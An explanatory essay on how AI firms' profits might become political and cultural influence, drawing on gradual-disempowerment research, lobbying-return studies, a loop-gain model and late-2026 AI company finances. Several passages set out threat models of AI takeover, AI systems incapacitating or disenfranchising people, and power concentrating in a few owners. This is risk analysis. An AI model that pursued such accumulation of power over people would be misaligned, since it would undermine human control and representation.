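# How economic power from AI turns into political and cultural influence, and back into economic power

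## The claim and the terms it uses

An influence loop is a cycle in which economic power brings political and cultural influence, which brings more economic power. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. In the AI version, companies that grow rich by replacing people with machines spend part of the gain on shaping policy and public opinion in their favor, which makes them richer still.

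*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, is the best-known statement of this claim. They first circulated their argument in January 2025. A revised version appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover.

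Kulveit and colleagues use the loop to answer an objection to that larger argument. If AI starts to take over paid work, voters could demand laws that protect jobs, and customers could favour firms that employ people, so politics and culture would protect people's place in the economy. The plain-language summary of their paper replies that the companies replacing workers have a reason to oppose such efforts. Their growing economic power helps them to shape policy and opinion, and so to gain more economic power.

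### Being needed as a form of control

Kulveit and colleagues treat the economy, culture and states as three systems that people influence in two ways. People exercise explicit control through recognised channels, mainly voting and choosing what to buy. They have implicit control because these systems need them. Economies have needed workers, and states have needed taxpayers and officials, so both have had to stay roughly bearable for those people, whether or not anyone voted for that.

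Shoppers have explicit control over a supermarket. If enough of them dislike its bread and go elsewhere, the owner changes the bread or loses their business. The staff have implicit control because the owner needs people to stack the shelves. If the pay is too low or the manager is a bully, they leave and the shelves stay empty, so the owner has a reason to keep the job tolerable. If machines take over the shelves and the tills, shoppers can still choose their bread, but the staff lose that control. If most other workplaces do the same, many of the shoppers will also have less money to spend, which reduces their explicit control too.

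The same reasoning applies to culture, where machine-made art and companionship compete with the human kind, and to government, where a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation. Kulveit and colleagues go further and claim that the need for human participation is the only reason these systems have stayed aligned with human interests. This is a strong historical claim, because courts, constitutions and moral beliefs have also restrained rulers. A defender could answer that courts and constitutions have themselves depended on officials and soldiers willing to uphold them.

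### Three different losers

Writers on AI and power often run together three outcomes that differ in who loses and to whom.

A few companies or people may gain power over everyone else. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote an introduction to this danger for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Her announcement of it, *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, describes a small group that amasses huge, unchecked power with the help of AI. Automation would lower the value of other people's labour and give the group a large AI workforce. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagined a United States that still holds elections, which are won by the candidate who offers the best handouts. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a handful of human oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

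Citizens may lose leverage over their own state. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments respond to people because people drive the economy, and that once AI drives it, governments will no longer need people's support. The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. This could happen without any company becoming powerful, because a state that owned all the AI would have just as little need of its taxpayers.

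Humans as a whole may lose influence to AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say in where civilisation goes. The paper calls this permanent disempowerment if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. It scores human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong) and treats the chance of permanent loss separately. The scale does not measure how influence is divided among people, so an oligarchy of AI owners and a working democracy could have similar scores. This is a good reason to keep the concentration of power separate from the loss of human control.

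The influence loop leads most directly to the concentration of power, because companies have human owners and managers. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, something else has to happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests accumulated delegation, in which people hand over decisions until they keep little more than formal authority, as when a company board approves whatever its AI system recommends. Evidence for the loop is not evidence for this further step. For example, a record lobbying budget shows that a company seeks influence, but not whether people or machines make its decisions.

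Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction or something close to it. Human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources, and people with no influence could not ensure they received it. This conclusion is the furthest from anything researchers can now observe.

### Neither a coup nor an AI takeover

Gradual disempowerment requires neither people plotting to seize the state, as in a coup, nor AI systems seizing control from people, as in an AI takeover. The takeover scenario has motivated most work on existential risk from AI. But as 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out, gradual disempowerment could happen even if developers stopped AI systems from seeking power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses the work of Kulveit and colleagues alongside that of the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three mechanisms. Gradual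 disempowerment doesn't require the first, domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people. The other two are incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to get the things they want, and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future.

Power can also become concentrated among humans without a coup. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, summarizes Hadshar's view as a warning that elections might continue but no longer matter.

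Some of these steps are deliberate. A company that lobbies against a tax knows what it is doing and probably knows what it will save. The claim is that the combined result of many such steps can come about without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the process to competition, in which decision-makers at every level face pressure to use fewer people, and those who resist lose their place to those who do not. A firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty has higher costs than a rival that has automated, and in time the rival takes its customers.

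This is in some tension with the loop, because competition forces firms to automate but also drives down their profits, leaving them little to spend on politics. Zingales finds that firms facing weak competition have the most political power. The two halves of the argument fit together best if competition is strong among the many businesses that use AI and weak among the few that supply it. Much of the claim therefore depends on whether the suppliers can keep large profits.

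Researchers also disagree about the course of the gradual process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional and caused by many agents, but describes disruptions that accumulate until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The account by Kulveit and colleagues does not require such an event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. That assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment and political unrest could leave a country less able or less willing to keep developing AI.

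### Four terms for power and profit

Instrumental power is influence that a company gains by deliberate acts such as lobbying, donations and advertising. For decades, for example, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and lobbied against restrictions on cigarettes. These acts cost money and had a purpose, so investigators could later trace many of them through company records.

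Structural power is harder to trace. It is the influence a company has because the state needs its investment, products or knowledge, whether or not the company lobbies. *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016) recounts the political scientist Charles Lindblom's argument that businesses in a capitalist economy decide where capital goes, so politicians have to pay attention to them. *Structural Power in Latin America* (Fairfield, 2016) gives the example of a tax reform in Chile, where business owners in the top 1% received more than 22% of national income and paid an average effective tax rate of roughly 15%. In 2014 President Michelle Bachelet proposed collecting more tax from the wealthiest to pay for education. Businesses warned that investment would stop and unemployment would rise, and the government conceded core parts of the bill. A student leader complained that if the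 economy slowed, it would be because the same businesses had stopped investing.

Such a warning works only on policymakers who believe it. Fairfield notes that even expert economists may disagree about how a reform will affect investment. Media access and close ties with officials, which are forms of instrumental power, make a company's warnings more credible and so can add to its structural power. Fairfield writes in *Structural power in comparative political economy* that business can shape policy when either kind of power is strong, and does so more consistently when both are. Public protest can outweigh both. In Chile, mass student demonstrations in 2011 and 2012 broke business's tacit veto over tax policy, and business later won its concessions when no comparable movement was pressing for the bill.

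A state can depend on a service as well as on investment. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes a dispute in February 2021 over the Australian government's proposal to make platforms pay for the news they distributed. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the parties reached an agreement. The companies acted deliberately, but their threats had force because so many Australians relied on the services.

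The other two terms, rent and regulatory capture, concern what influence can achieve. A rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use, for example from a monopoly, scarcity or a favourable rule. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or legislature serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Zingales's account of the East India Company contains examples of both. The company began in 1600 with a 15-year trade monopoly. When Parliament later chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the rival's stock to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the Treasury granted the monopoly again, supposedly for a few years. Each time it expired, the company lobbied and paid bribes for an extension, and it kept its monopoly until 1813 for most goods and until 1833 for tea. The extra profit it made because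 it had no competitors was a rent, and Parliament was captured because it kept renewing the monopoly in return for favours.

Zingales does not object to profit itself, because the prospect of temporary market power encourages firms to innovate. He worries when firms put their effort into lobbying instead. A firm earning large rents from market power has more money to spend on politics and more to lose if politicians turn against it. He thinks the circle can be broken. The United States weakened the hold of its industrial magnates with the Tillman Act of 1907, which banned corporate contributions to federal candidates, and with stronger antitrust law from 1914 onwards.

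### The links in order

For AI companies, one trip round the loop takes five links:

1. AI brings in revenue, and the companies keep a good part of it as profit instead of passing it on to customers, employees and suppliers. Company accounts give the best evidence, especially if they separate the cost of running AI models from the cost of building new ones.
2. The companies turn money into instrumental power through lobbying and election spending. Public filings record much of the spending, but they don't show how many votes or clauses it changed.
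3. Governments come to depend on the companies for investment, software or expertise, which gives the companies structural power. Contracts and the lack of alternative suppliers indicate how deep the dependence goes.
4. The companies reach the public through media and through the answers of their AI models. Experiments can measure whether people change their minds, and for how long.
5. The resulting policy raises the companies' income or protects it. This is the hardest link to establish, because a company may get a law it likes for reasons that have nothing to do with its influence.

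A slower process runs alongside the loop and does not depend on corporate lobbying. If AI profits replace wages as the main source of a state's revenue, citizens may lose the leverage that their work and taxes gave them. Judging that risk requires knowing how much of people's political representation came from the state's need for their work and taxes.

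## When influence compounds and when it dies out

The loop gain is the extra economic power that one extra unit of economic power yields after one trip round an influence loop. It determines whether a company that spends part of an extra dollar on lobbying ends up slightly richer or vastly richer. Each trip adds more than the one before if the gain is above 1, and less if it is below 1. In the second case the process settles, so the loop can run for years without making anyone much more powerful.

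### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration. Let *a* be the share of an extra dollar of profit that a company spends on influence, and let *r* be the extra profit that a further dollar of influence brings, counting profit before political spending. The loop gain is

g = a × r

The original dollar brings in g dollars on the first trip, g² on the second, and so on. If g is below 1, the total, including the original dollar, comes to

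1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

Suppose a company spends 0.1% of its extra profit on influence and earns $50 for each dollar it spends (r = 50). Each extra dollar of profit then puts a tenth of a cent into influence, which returns 5 cents. So g is 0.05, and the original dollar grows to about $1.05. If r is 220, which is close to a famous estimate for one American tax law, g is 0.22 and the dollar grows to $1.28. In both cases the company gains something, but then the process stops.

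If the company spends 0.5% instead, with r still at 220, loop gain rises to 1.1, so each round brings in 10% more than the last. After ten rounds the original dollar has grown to about $18.50. The formula sets no limit on this growth, but in practice there are only so many taxes to cut, and rivals and voters start to resist. If each round takes two years, the length of a US Congress, growth of 10% a round is just under 5% a year, and plenty of companies grow faster than that without any help from politicians.

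### What raises and lowers the gain

Competition tends to keep both a and r low because it leaves firms little profit to spend on politics and little reason to spend it. According to a summary of Zingales's paper on ProMarket, the blog of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, a firm in a crowded market is small, so it would pay the full cost of lobbying for a better rule but receive only a small share of the benefit.

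Concentrated markets do not always produce Zingales's vicious circle. He names six conditions outside the market that affect how far it goes. A digest by the CFA Institute (2018), an association of investment professionals, mentions the state of the media market, the independence of prosecutors and judges, and campaign finance law. All of these can lower r. A politician will hesitate to do a company a favour if a newspaper is likely to expose it or a court to strike it down. For the same reason, r would probably rise if governments came to need their citizens' work and taxes less.

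Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) modeled this circle mathematically in *Market Competition and Political Influence* and found that it has a limit. Once one company becomes too dominant, its interests diverge from the policymaker's. For example, a politician who benefits from protecting a company would not want it to become so secure that it no longer needed protection. In the terms used here, r falls as the company grows, and the loop gain eventually drops below 1.

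Callander and colleagues show that the split between politician and company can make the market even less efficient, both now and in the long run, even though it might be expected to help competition. After the loop stops growing, the public may still be left with a protected company, high prices and little innovation.

Political reform can also change the share that companies spend on influence. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish formal power, which comes from political institutions such as the vote, from de facto power, which people obtain by other means, including lobbying and force. In their model, democracy gives workers formal power, so the landowning elite has a reason to invest more in de facto power. This investment can cancel some or even all of the change. One possible result is what they call a captured democracy, in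 which elections survive but economic rules still favour the elite. One of their examples is the American South after the Civil War, where formerly enslaved men gained the vote but white landowners used violence and restrictive laws to keep farm labour cheap.

A company facing a new tax is in a similar position to those landowners. The tax reduces its profits, but it may also lead the company to spend a larger share of them on politics. Whether the tax survives depends partly on how freely the company can turn money into influence. When Acemoglu and Robinson add limits on the elite's de facto power to their model, changes in political institutions are offset less completely.

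### What a dollar of lobbying brings back

The figure of 220 comes from a tax holiday. American companies owed tax of up to 35% on their foreign profits, but only when they brought the money home. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let them do so once at an effective rate of 5.25%, by taxing only 15% of the amount. Economists can rarely see what a company gains from a tax law, because tax returns are confidential. This time the sums were so large that companies reported them in their audited accounts. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared these sums with lobbying records and identified 93 firms that had lobbied for the tax break. Together these firms spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion, or about $220 for every dollar spent.

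This is an average return, whereas r is the marginal return, the profit from one more dollar. Suppose a company's first $1 million of lobbying brings it $100 million and its second brings it $2 million. Its average return is $51 per dollar, but it should expect at most $2 per dollar from a third million.

The average is also based on attributing the whole saving to lobbying, which assumes Congress would otherwise have done nothing. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes how favourable the circumstances were. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal. Repealing it would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and in an election year Congress was open to proposals for using the money. Firms could also benefit without lobbying. Those outside the group of 93 brought home about $90 billion,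 and at the same rate they would have saved roughly $27 billion.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the return on additional spending. They measured how much each firm's political spending had risen since the previous Congress, and looked for something that would affect this spending without directly affecting how much money the firm brought home. They chose the ideology of the member of Congress to whom the firm had historically given the most, reasoning that a firm with a conservative ally needs to spend less to win a tax cut. By this method, an additional $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings for the median firm, about a seventh of the earlier figure. They regard this as an upper bound.

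Even so, 32 is hard to treat as a value of r. Once the law had passed, every company paid the same low rate whatever it had spent on lobbying, and its saving depended on how much money it had abroad. A comparison between companies may therefore show that those with more money abroad lobbied harder, but not how much an extra million spent on lobbying improved the law's chances in Congress. Using the choice of ally avoids this problem only if firms with conservative allies do not differ in other ways that affect their foreign profits.

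Another difficulty is that researchers are drawn to spectacular successes. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knew whether such a return was normal. In 2011 a coalition called WIN America campaigned for a second holiday, and the Center for Public Integrity (2011) found that the coalition and its members had spent millions of dollars and employed dozens of lobbyists. The plan had 73 co-sponsors in Congress, but the official estimate of its cost was $80 billion, and research groups of both left and right opposed it. Citizens for Tax Justice, one of those opponents, reported that the coalition had suspended its lobbying, which had returned nothing by then. In December 2017, Congress cut the tax on the same offshore profits to 15.5% or less. The research group ITEP estimated that the 15.5% rate would save Apple alone almost $44 billion. It is unclear how much of the tax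 cut the companies owed to their failed campaign six years earlier.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) avoided the bias towards successes by including every energy policy that members of Congress introduced in 2007 and 2008, apart from those in spending bills. Of these 538 policies, only 45 became law. Kang tracked individual policies instead of whole bills because legislators often move a provision from a failing bill to another. For instance, an extension of a solar tax credit failed as part of an energy bill and then passed as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Kang sorted the largest energy lobbies into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and modelled each as choosing its spending based on what it expected the others to do.

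Lobbying changed the average policy's chance of passing by just 0.05 percentage points. Supporters and opponents cancelled out about 20% of each other's effect. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, so even that small change was worth more than $250,000. The coalitions therefore made average returns of 137% to 152% after costs, or roughly $2.40 to $2.50 back for each dollar spent.

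In Kang's main model, lobbying was better at blocking policies than at passing them. Spending $3 million on unopposed lobbying could raise a policy's chance of passing by at most 0.05 percentage points, but could lower it by about 1.2 percentage points. The second figure is uncertain, and the difference disappears under another version of the model. But the difference fits how Congress works, because a new law has to survive several committees and votes, while its opponents need to win only once. An industry that mainly wants to avoid new rules may therefore have a higher r than one that needs a new subsidy.

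For each estimate of r, the table shows what share of its extra profit a company would have to spend on influence for the loop gain to reach 1 if that estimate were correct. One estimate comes from a 2009 study in the *American Journal of Political Science*. Sonecon's *Political Contributions and Their Effect on Shareholders* (2012), a consultancy report, cites the study as finding that an extra dollar of lobbying was associated with $6 to $20 in new tax benefits.

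| Estimate | Return on a dollar | Share of extra profit needed for a loop gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues, average for one tax law | $220 | 0.45% |
| Chen and colleagues, same law, additional spending | $32 | 3.1% |
| 2009 study cited by Sonecon | $6 to $20 | 5% to 17% |
| Kang, average for all energy policies | about $2.40 to $2.50 | about 40% |

A company could easily spend 0.45% of its extra profit on politics, but it is hard to imagine one spending 40%. The estimates at the bottom of the table seem to best represent ordinary lobbying, so a single company's loop through legislation probably dies out in most cases. However, Kang's figures may understate lobbying's effect because they begin when a legislator introduces a policy. Lobbyists may have their greatest effect earlier, by deciding what legislators propose or by keeping a threatening idea off the agenda.

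### Why companies spend so little

Companies spend far less on lobbying than its apparent returns would justify. The average policy in Kang's data was worth $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied for or against. The economist Gordon Tullock noticed a similar gap in 1972, and *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) made it famous.

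Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that campaign contributions are mostly not an attempt to buy policy. Individuals, not special interests, gave most of the money, and they gave more as their incomes rose, much as people spend more on holidays. As a share of the economy, contributions had not risen appreciably in over a century. Of the earlier studies they reviewed, only one in four supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda, 2004) looked at whether changes in campaign finance law moved the share prices of companies that donate heavily, as they should if donations were so profitable. It found that investors did not value donations in this way.

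This explanation works better for donations than for lobbying. Businesses accounted for 87% of American lobbying spending in 2019, according to OpenSecrets figures cited in *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024). A business is unlikely to hire lobbyists year after year just to take part in politics. The 2003 paper also predates super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections.

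Much of the lobbying puzzle disappears if the last dollar spent earns much less than the average one. Kang assumes that each coalition keeps spending until a further dollar brings back exactly a dollar. At that point r is 1, so the loop gain equals a, which is below 1 unless a company spends all its extra profit on politics. Free-riding could also hold spending down, since a company that pays for a campaign shares the benefit with everyone who did not. Kang also suggests that only some firms have access to the people who matter. If so, the rest could earn high returns in principle but have no way to spend the money.

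Kang's assumption also implies that a company already lobbying as much as is profitable has no reason to lobby more just because it has more cash. It will lobby more if it has more to gain, and a larger share of the market gives it more to gain from the same rule.

Mergers can be used to test this because they suddenly change a company's market position. Cowgill and colleagues begin with a model in which two identical firms merge into a monopoly. Before the merger, the firms lose part of the benefit of any favourable regulation by undercutting each other, so a small regulatory favour is worth about an eighth more to the monopoly than to the two firms combined.

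A study of mergers among American companies from 1999 to 2017 used two methods. One tracked the merging firms before and after the deal, treating them as a single unit throughout. The other used differences in how exposed companies were to economy-wide waves of mergers. Both gave similar results. After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15% to 35%. Campaign contributions rose by $4,000 to $10,000, though not every version of the analysis confirmed this. Companies also became more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, and those that did lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

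Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that lobbying increased before the mergers, which is evidence against the idea that the companies were lobbying to have them approved. Their result conflicts with a 2023 study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, which found no strong relationship between the concentration of an industry and the concentration of its lobbying. The two studies address different questions, and the merger study is the better guide to what happens when a particular company gains market power. It supports the part of the loop that runs from market power to political spending, but it does not measure whether the spending worked.

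### Three systems at once

A weak feedback loop between companies and legislators could still be part of a stronger one. The appendix to the first version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper describes six ways that power in the economy, culture or states becomes influence in another of the three. The table gives examples.

| Influence from | On the economy | On culture | On states |
|---|---|---|---|
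| Economy | – | Advertising, sponsorship, buying media outlets | Lobbying, donations, politicians' wish for prosperity |
| Culture | Consumer tastes, attitudes to work, stigma against an industry | – | Public opinion, votes, protest |
| States | Taxes, property law, regulation | School curricula, public funding, limits on expression | – |

As a second illustration, suppose that one unit of influence in any of these systems gives AI companies 0.6 of a unit in each of the other two a round later. A unit in the economy then produces 0.6 in culture and 0.6 in states, or 1.2 in total. Each part of that produces 1.2 times itself in the next round, so the total grows from 1 to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73. Someone who studied only companies and Congress would miss this growth and conclude that the loop dies out quickly, because a unit that passes from one system to another and back returns as only 0.6 × 0.6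 = 0.36. The total grows as long as every cross-effect is above 0.5. If every cross-effect is 0.4, the total shrinks by a factor of 0.8 a round.

The six effects form a three-by-three matrix with zeros on its diagonal. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the long-run growth factor. When the mix of influence keeps the same proportions from one round to the next, each round multiplies it by this factor. If all six effects are equal, the growth factor is twice the size of each effect.

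Some effects could work against the companies. Kulveit and colleagues stress that these connections carry influence whether or not it is good for people, and the same must be true for AI companies. If the companies' growing presence in people's lives caused so much resentment that voters pushed governments to act against them, the effect of culture on states would be negative. If that effect changed from 0.6 to −0.6 and the other five stayed the same, the companies' influence would shrink to 0.36 of its size every two rounds instead of growing.

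Nobody has measured these six effects, and it is not obvious what unit could be used to compare a dollar of profit, a vote and a change in public taste. *The Market for Political Influence*, an undated working paper, points out that even within politics, researchers have studied lobbying, campaign contributions and other channels of influence one at a time. If a donation gets a lobbyist a meeting, a study of donations or lobbying alone will misjudge what the two achieve together.

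## What AI companies earn and who keeps it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought in $17 billion from July to September 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, brought in about $10 billion. Both companies spent more than they earned. The loop from economic power to influence and back depends on someone having money left over, and so far much of this income goes straight to the suppliers of chips and data centres.

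### How reliable the figures are

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public. US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the quarterly ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) lists annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At the third-quarter rate, revenue would be $68 billion a year.

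OpenAI is still privately held, so most of its revenue figures come from leaks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person. Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, much the same as two months earlier.

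In late September, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop*, also citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the quarterly total. At that rate, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than OpenAI earned in an average two months of the previous quarter. The $50 billion figure fits the quarterly total better. But "annual recurring revenue" has no standard definition and can include contracts that have not yet brought in any money.

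Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may also be smaller than it looks. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays $100 there and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic could record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or just $80 of revenue, with the same profit either way. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Anthropic records the larger figure, which makes its revenue look higher compared with companies that record the smaller one.

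The sums are larger further down the supply chain. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for AI, reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026). That is more than three times what Anthropic and OpenAI together earned in the following quarter. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI.

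### Why revenue is not spendable power

Figures in ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) show that Anthropic had about $1.03 in costs for each dollar of revenue: 58 cents for computing, 12 cents for a non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations, and 33 cents for everything else. The company therefore made an operating loss of about 3 cents per dollar. If share-based pay and the donation charge are left out, it made a profit of 15 cents.

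The computing bill alone does not show how much Anthropic spent on answering customers' requests and how much on training new models. If most of it went to training, Anthropic could become very profitable by training less, at least until customers left for a rival's newer model. If most of it went to answering requests, Anthropic would need higher prices or cheaper computing to increase its profits.

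Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026, $80.7 billion, is a poor guide to its finances because most of it came from a rise in the value of the company's shares. As Nolan explains, $72.4 billion of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the investors' right to them, and the company has to record the increase as a loss although it pays out no cash. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) attributes the net loss to the cost of computing, but the operating loss for those six months was only $693 million.

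Cash gives a better idea of what a company can do next year. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in the first half, and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its share sale in November raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the part due within twelve months at $70 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

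OpenAI is further from making a profit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report by The Information, again based on an unnamed source, that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Yet the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so a $100 million political campaign would use less than 0.1% of that.

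An unprofitable company can therefore start the loop with its investors' money. In the previous section's model, political spending was a share of extra profit, but here investors pay for the first rounds because they expect profits later. The loop is then faster to start but also easier to stop, because the money depends on investors' confidence. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a global fall in AI and technology shares in October as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off quickly.

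Founders have their own money, which they can put into politics without asking the company's board. Anthropic's seven co-founders together sold about 23.6 million shares at $83 each, or roughly $280 million per founder before tax. Business Today valued each founder's remaining shares at more than $18 billion, using the top of an earlier price range. At the price on the first day of trading, they were worth about $25 billion. The founders can't spend all of this, because selling so many shares at once would push the price down, but they could borrow against the shares or give some away.

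Owning shares is different from controlling a company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. People who bought ordinary shares in November supplied most of the new money but got little say in how the company uses it.

A company can also have power because it controls something scarce. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that customers wanted more computing capacity than it could provide. When computing capacity is scarce, the owners of chips and data centres can decide which AI companies grow, and even a developer with plenty of cash may have to wait for access.

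### Whether a few companies will keep the gains

The high cost of computing favours large companies. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year deals. A small rival that can't promise to spend billions of dollars years ahead would have to pay the higher price for all its computing. Training also favours large companies, because a model costs the same to train whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

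Large companies also have more customers to learn from and more ways to reach new ones. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a weekly total of almost 1.2 billion. OpenAI can offer all of these users a new product the day it is ready. If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, the leading company could become harder to catch. Mowshowitz writes that automating this work is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

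But no developer has held the lead for long. Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026. OpenAI then caught up in growth during the third quarter, helped by new models and aggressive price cuts, before its revenue stalled in the autumn. Its new model GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much as two others it sells. Developers also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these were about three months behind the leading closed models on average. If a developer raised its prices sharply, many customers would have a reason to switch to an open-weight model.

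In their 2025 paper *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the idea that one company must win the AI market. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is a standard example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes under the same streets. AI has a similar upfront cost in training, but every extra request also needs computing, so the cost of serving customers keeps rising with use.

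Even if AI is not a natural monopoly, a handful of companies could make large profits. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think there is a good chance that the returns from automating work will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. They aren't certain, because the outcome depends on how strongly buyers and sellers in several markets respond to price changes.

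In the third quarter, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used so much more. Falling prices do not hurt a developer much while demand grows this fast, but they would hurt badly if demand levelled off, particularly if the developer had already promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

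The surplus from AI is what remains of the gains after everyone has covered their costs, and who keeps it depends on where competition is weakest.

| Market conditions | Who probably keeps most of the surplus |
|---|---|
| A few developers have much better models, and computing is plentiful | Those developers |
| Many models are about equally good, but chips and data centres are scarce | Chip makers and cloud owners |
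| Models and computing are cheap, but the firms using them face little competition | AI-using firms |
| Competition is strong at every stage | Consumers, through lower prices and better products |

In late 2026 the market looks most like one where chips and data centres are scarce. That makes Nvidia and the cloud companies more likely than the best-known AI developers to be at the centre of the influence loop. It also makes open-weight models a weaker safeguard than they seem, because anyone who runs one still needs computing power.

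The same companies often gain in more than one way. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing, take a cut of sales on their marketplaces and own large stakes in the company. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic stock as part of the November share sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. These companies benefit as suppliers if Anthropic spends all its revenue on computing, and as shareholders if it becomes very profitable.

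Consumers could receive most of the surplus and still gain little political influence. A person who saves $200 a year because software is cheaper will not hire a lobbyist to protect the saving. The loop between economic and political power would weaken in that case because the companies would have less to spend, not because consumers would use their gains to oppose them.

### From wages to capital

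Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so its annualised revenue was almost $13 million per employee. If customers pay for Claude with money they would otherwise have spent on wages, a large part of that money moves from workers to the owners of chips, data centres and shares. But a customer may instead keep all its staff and get more done.

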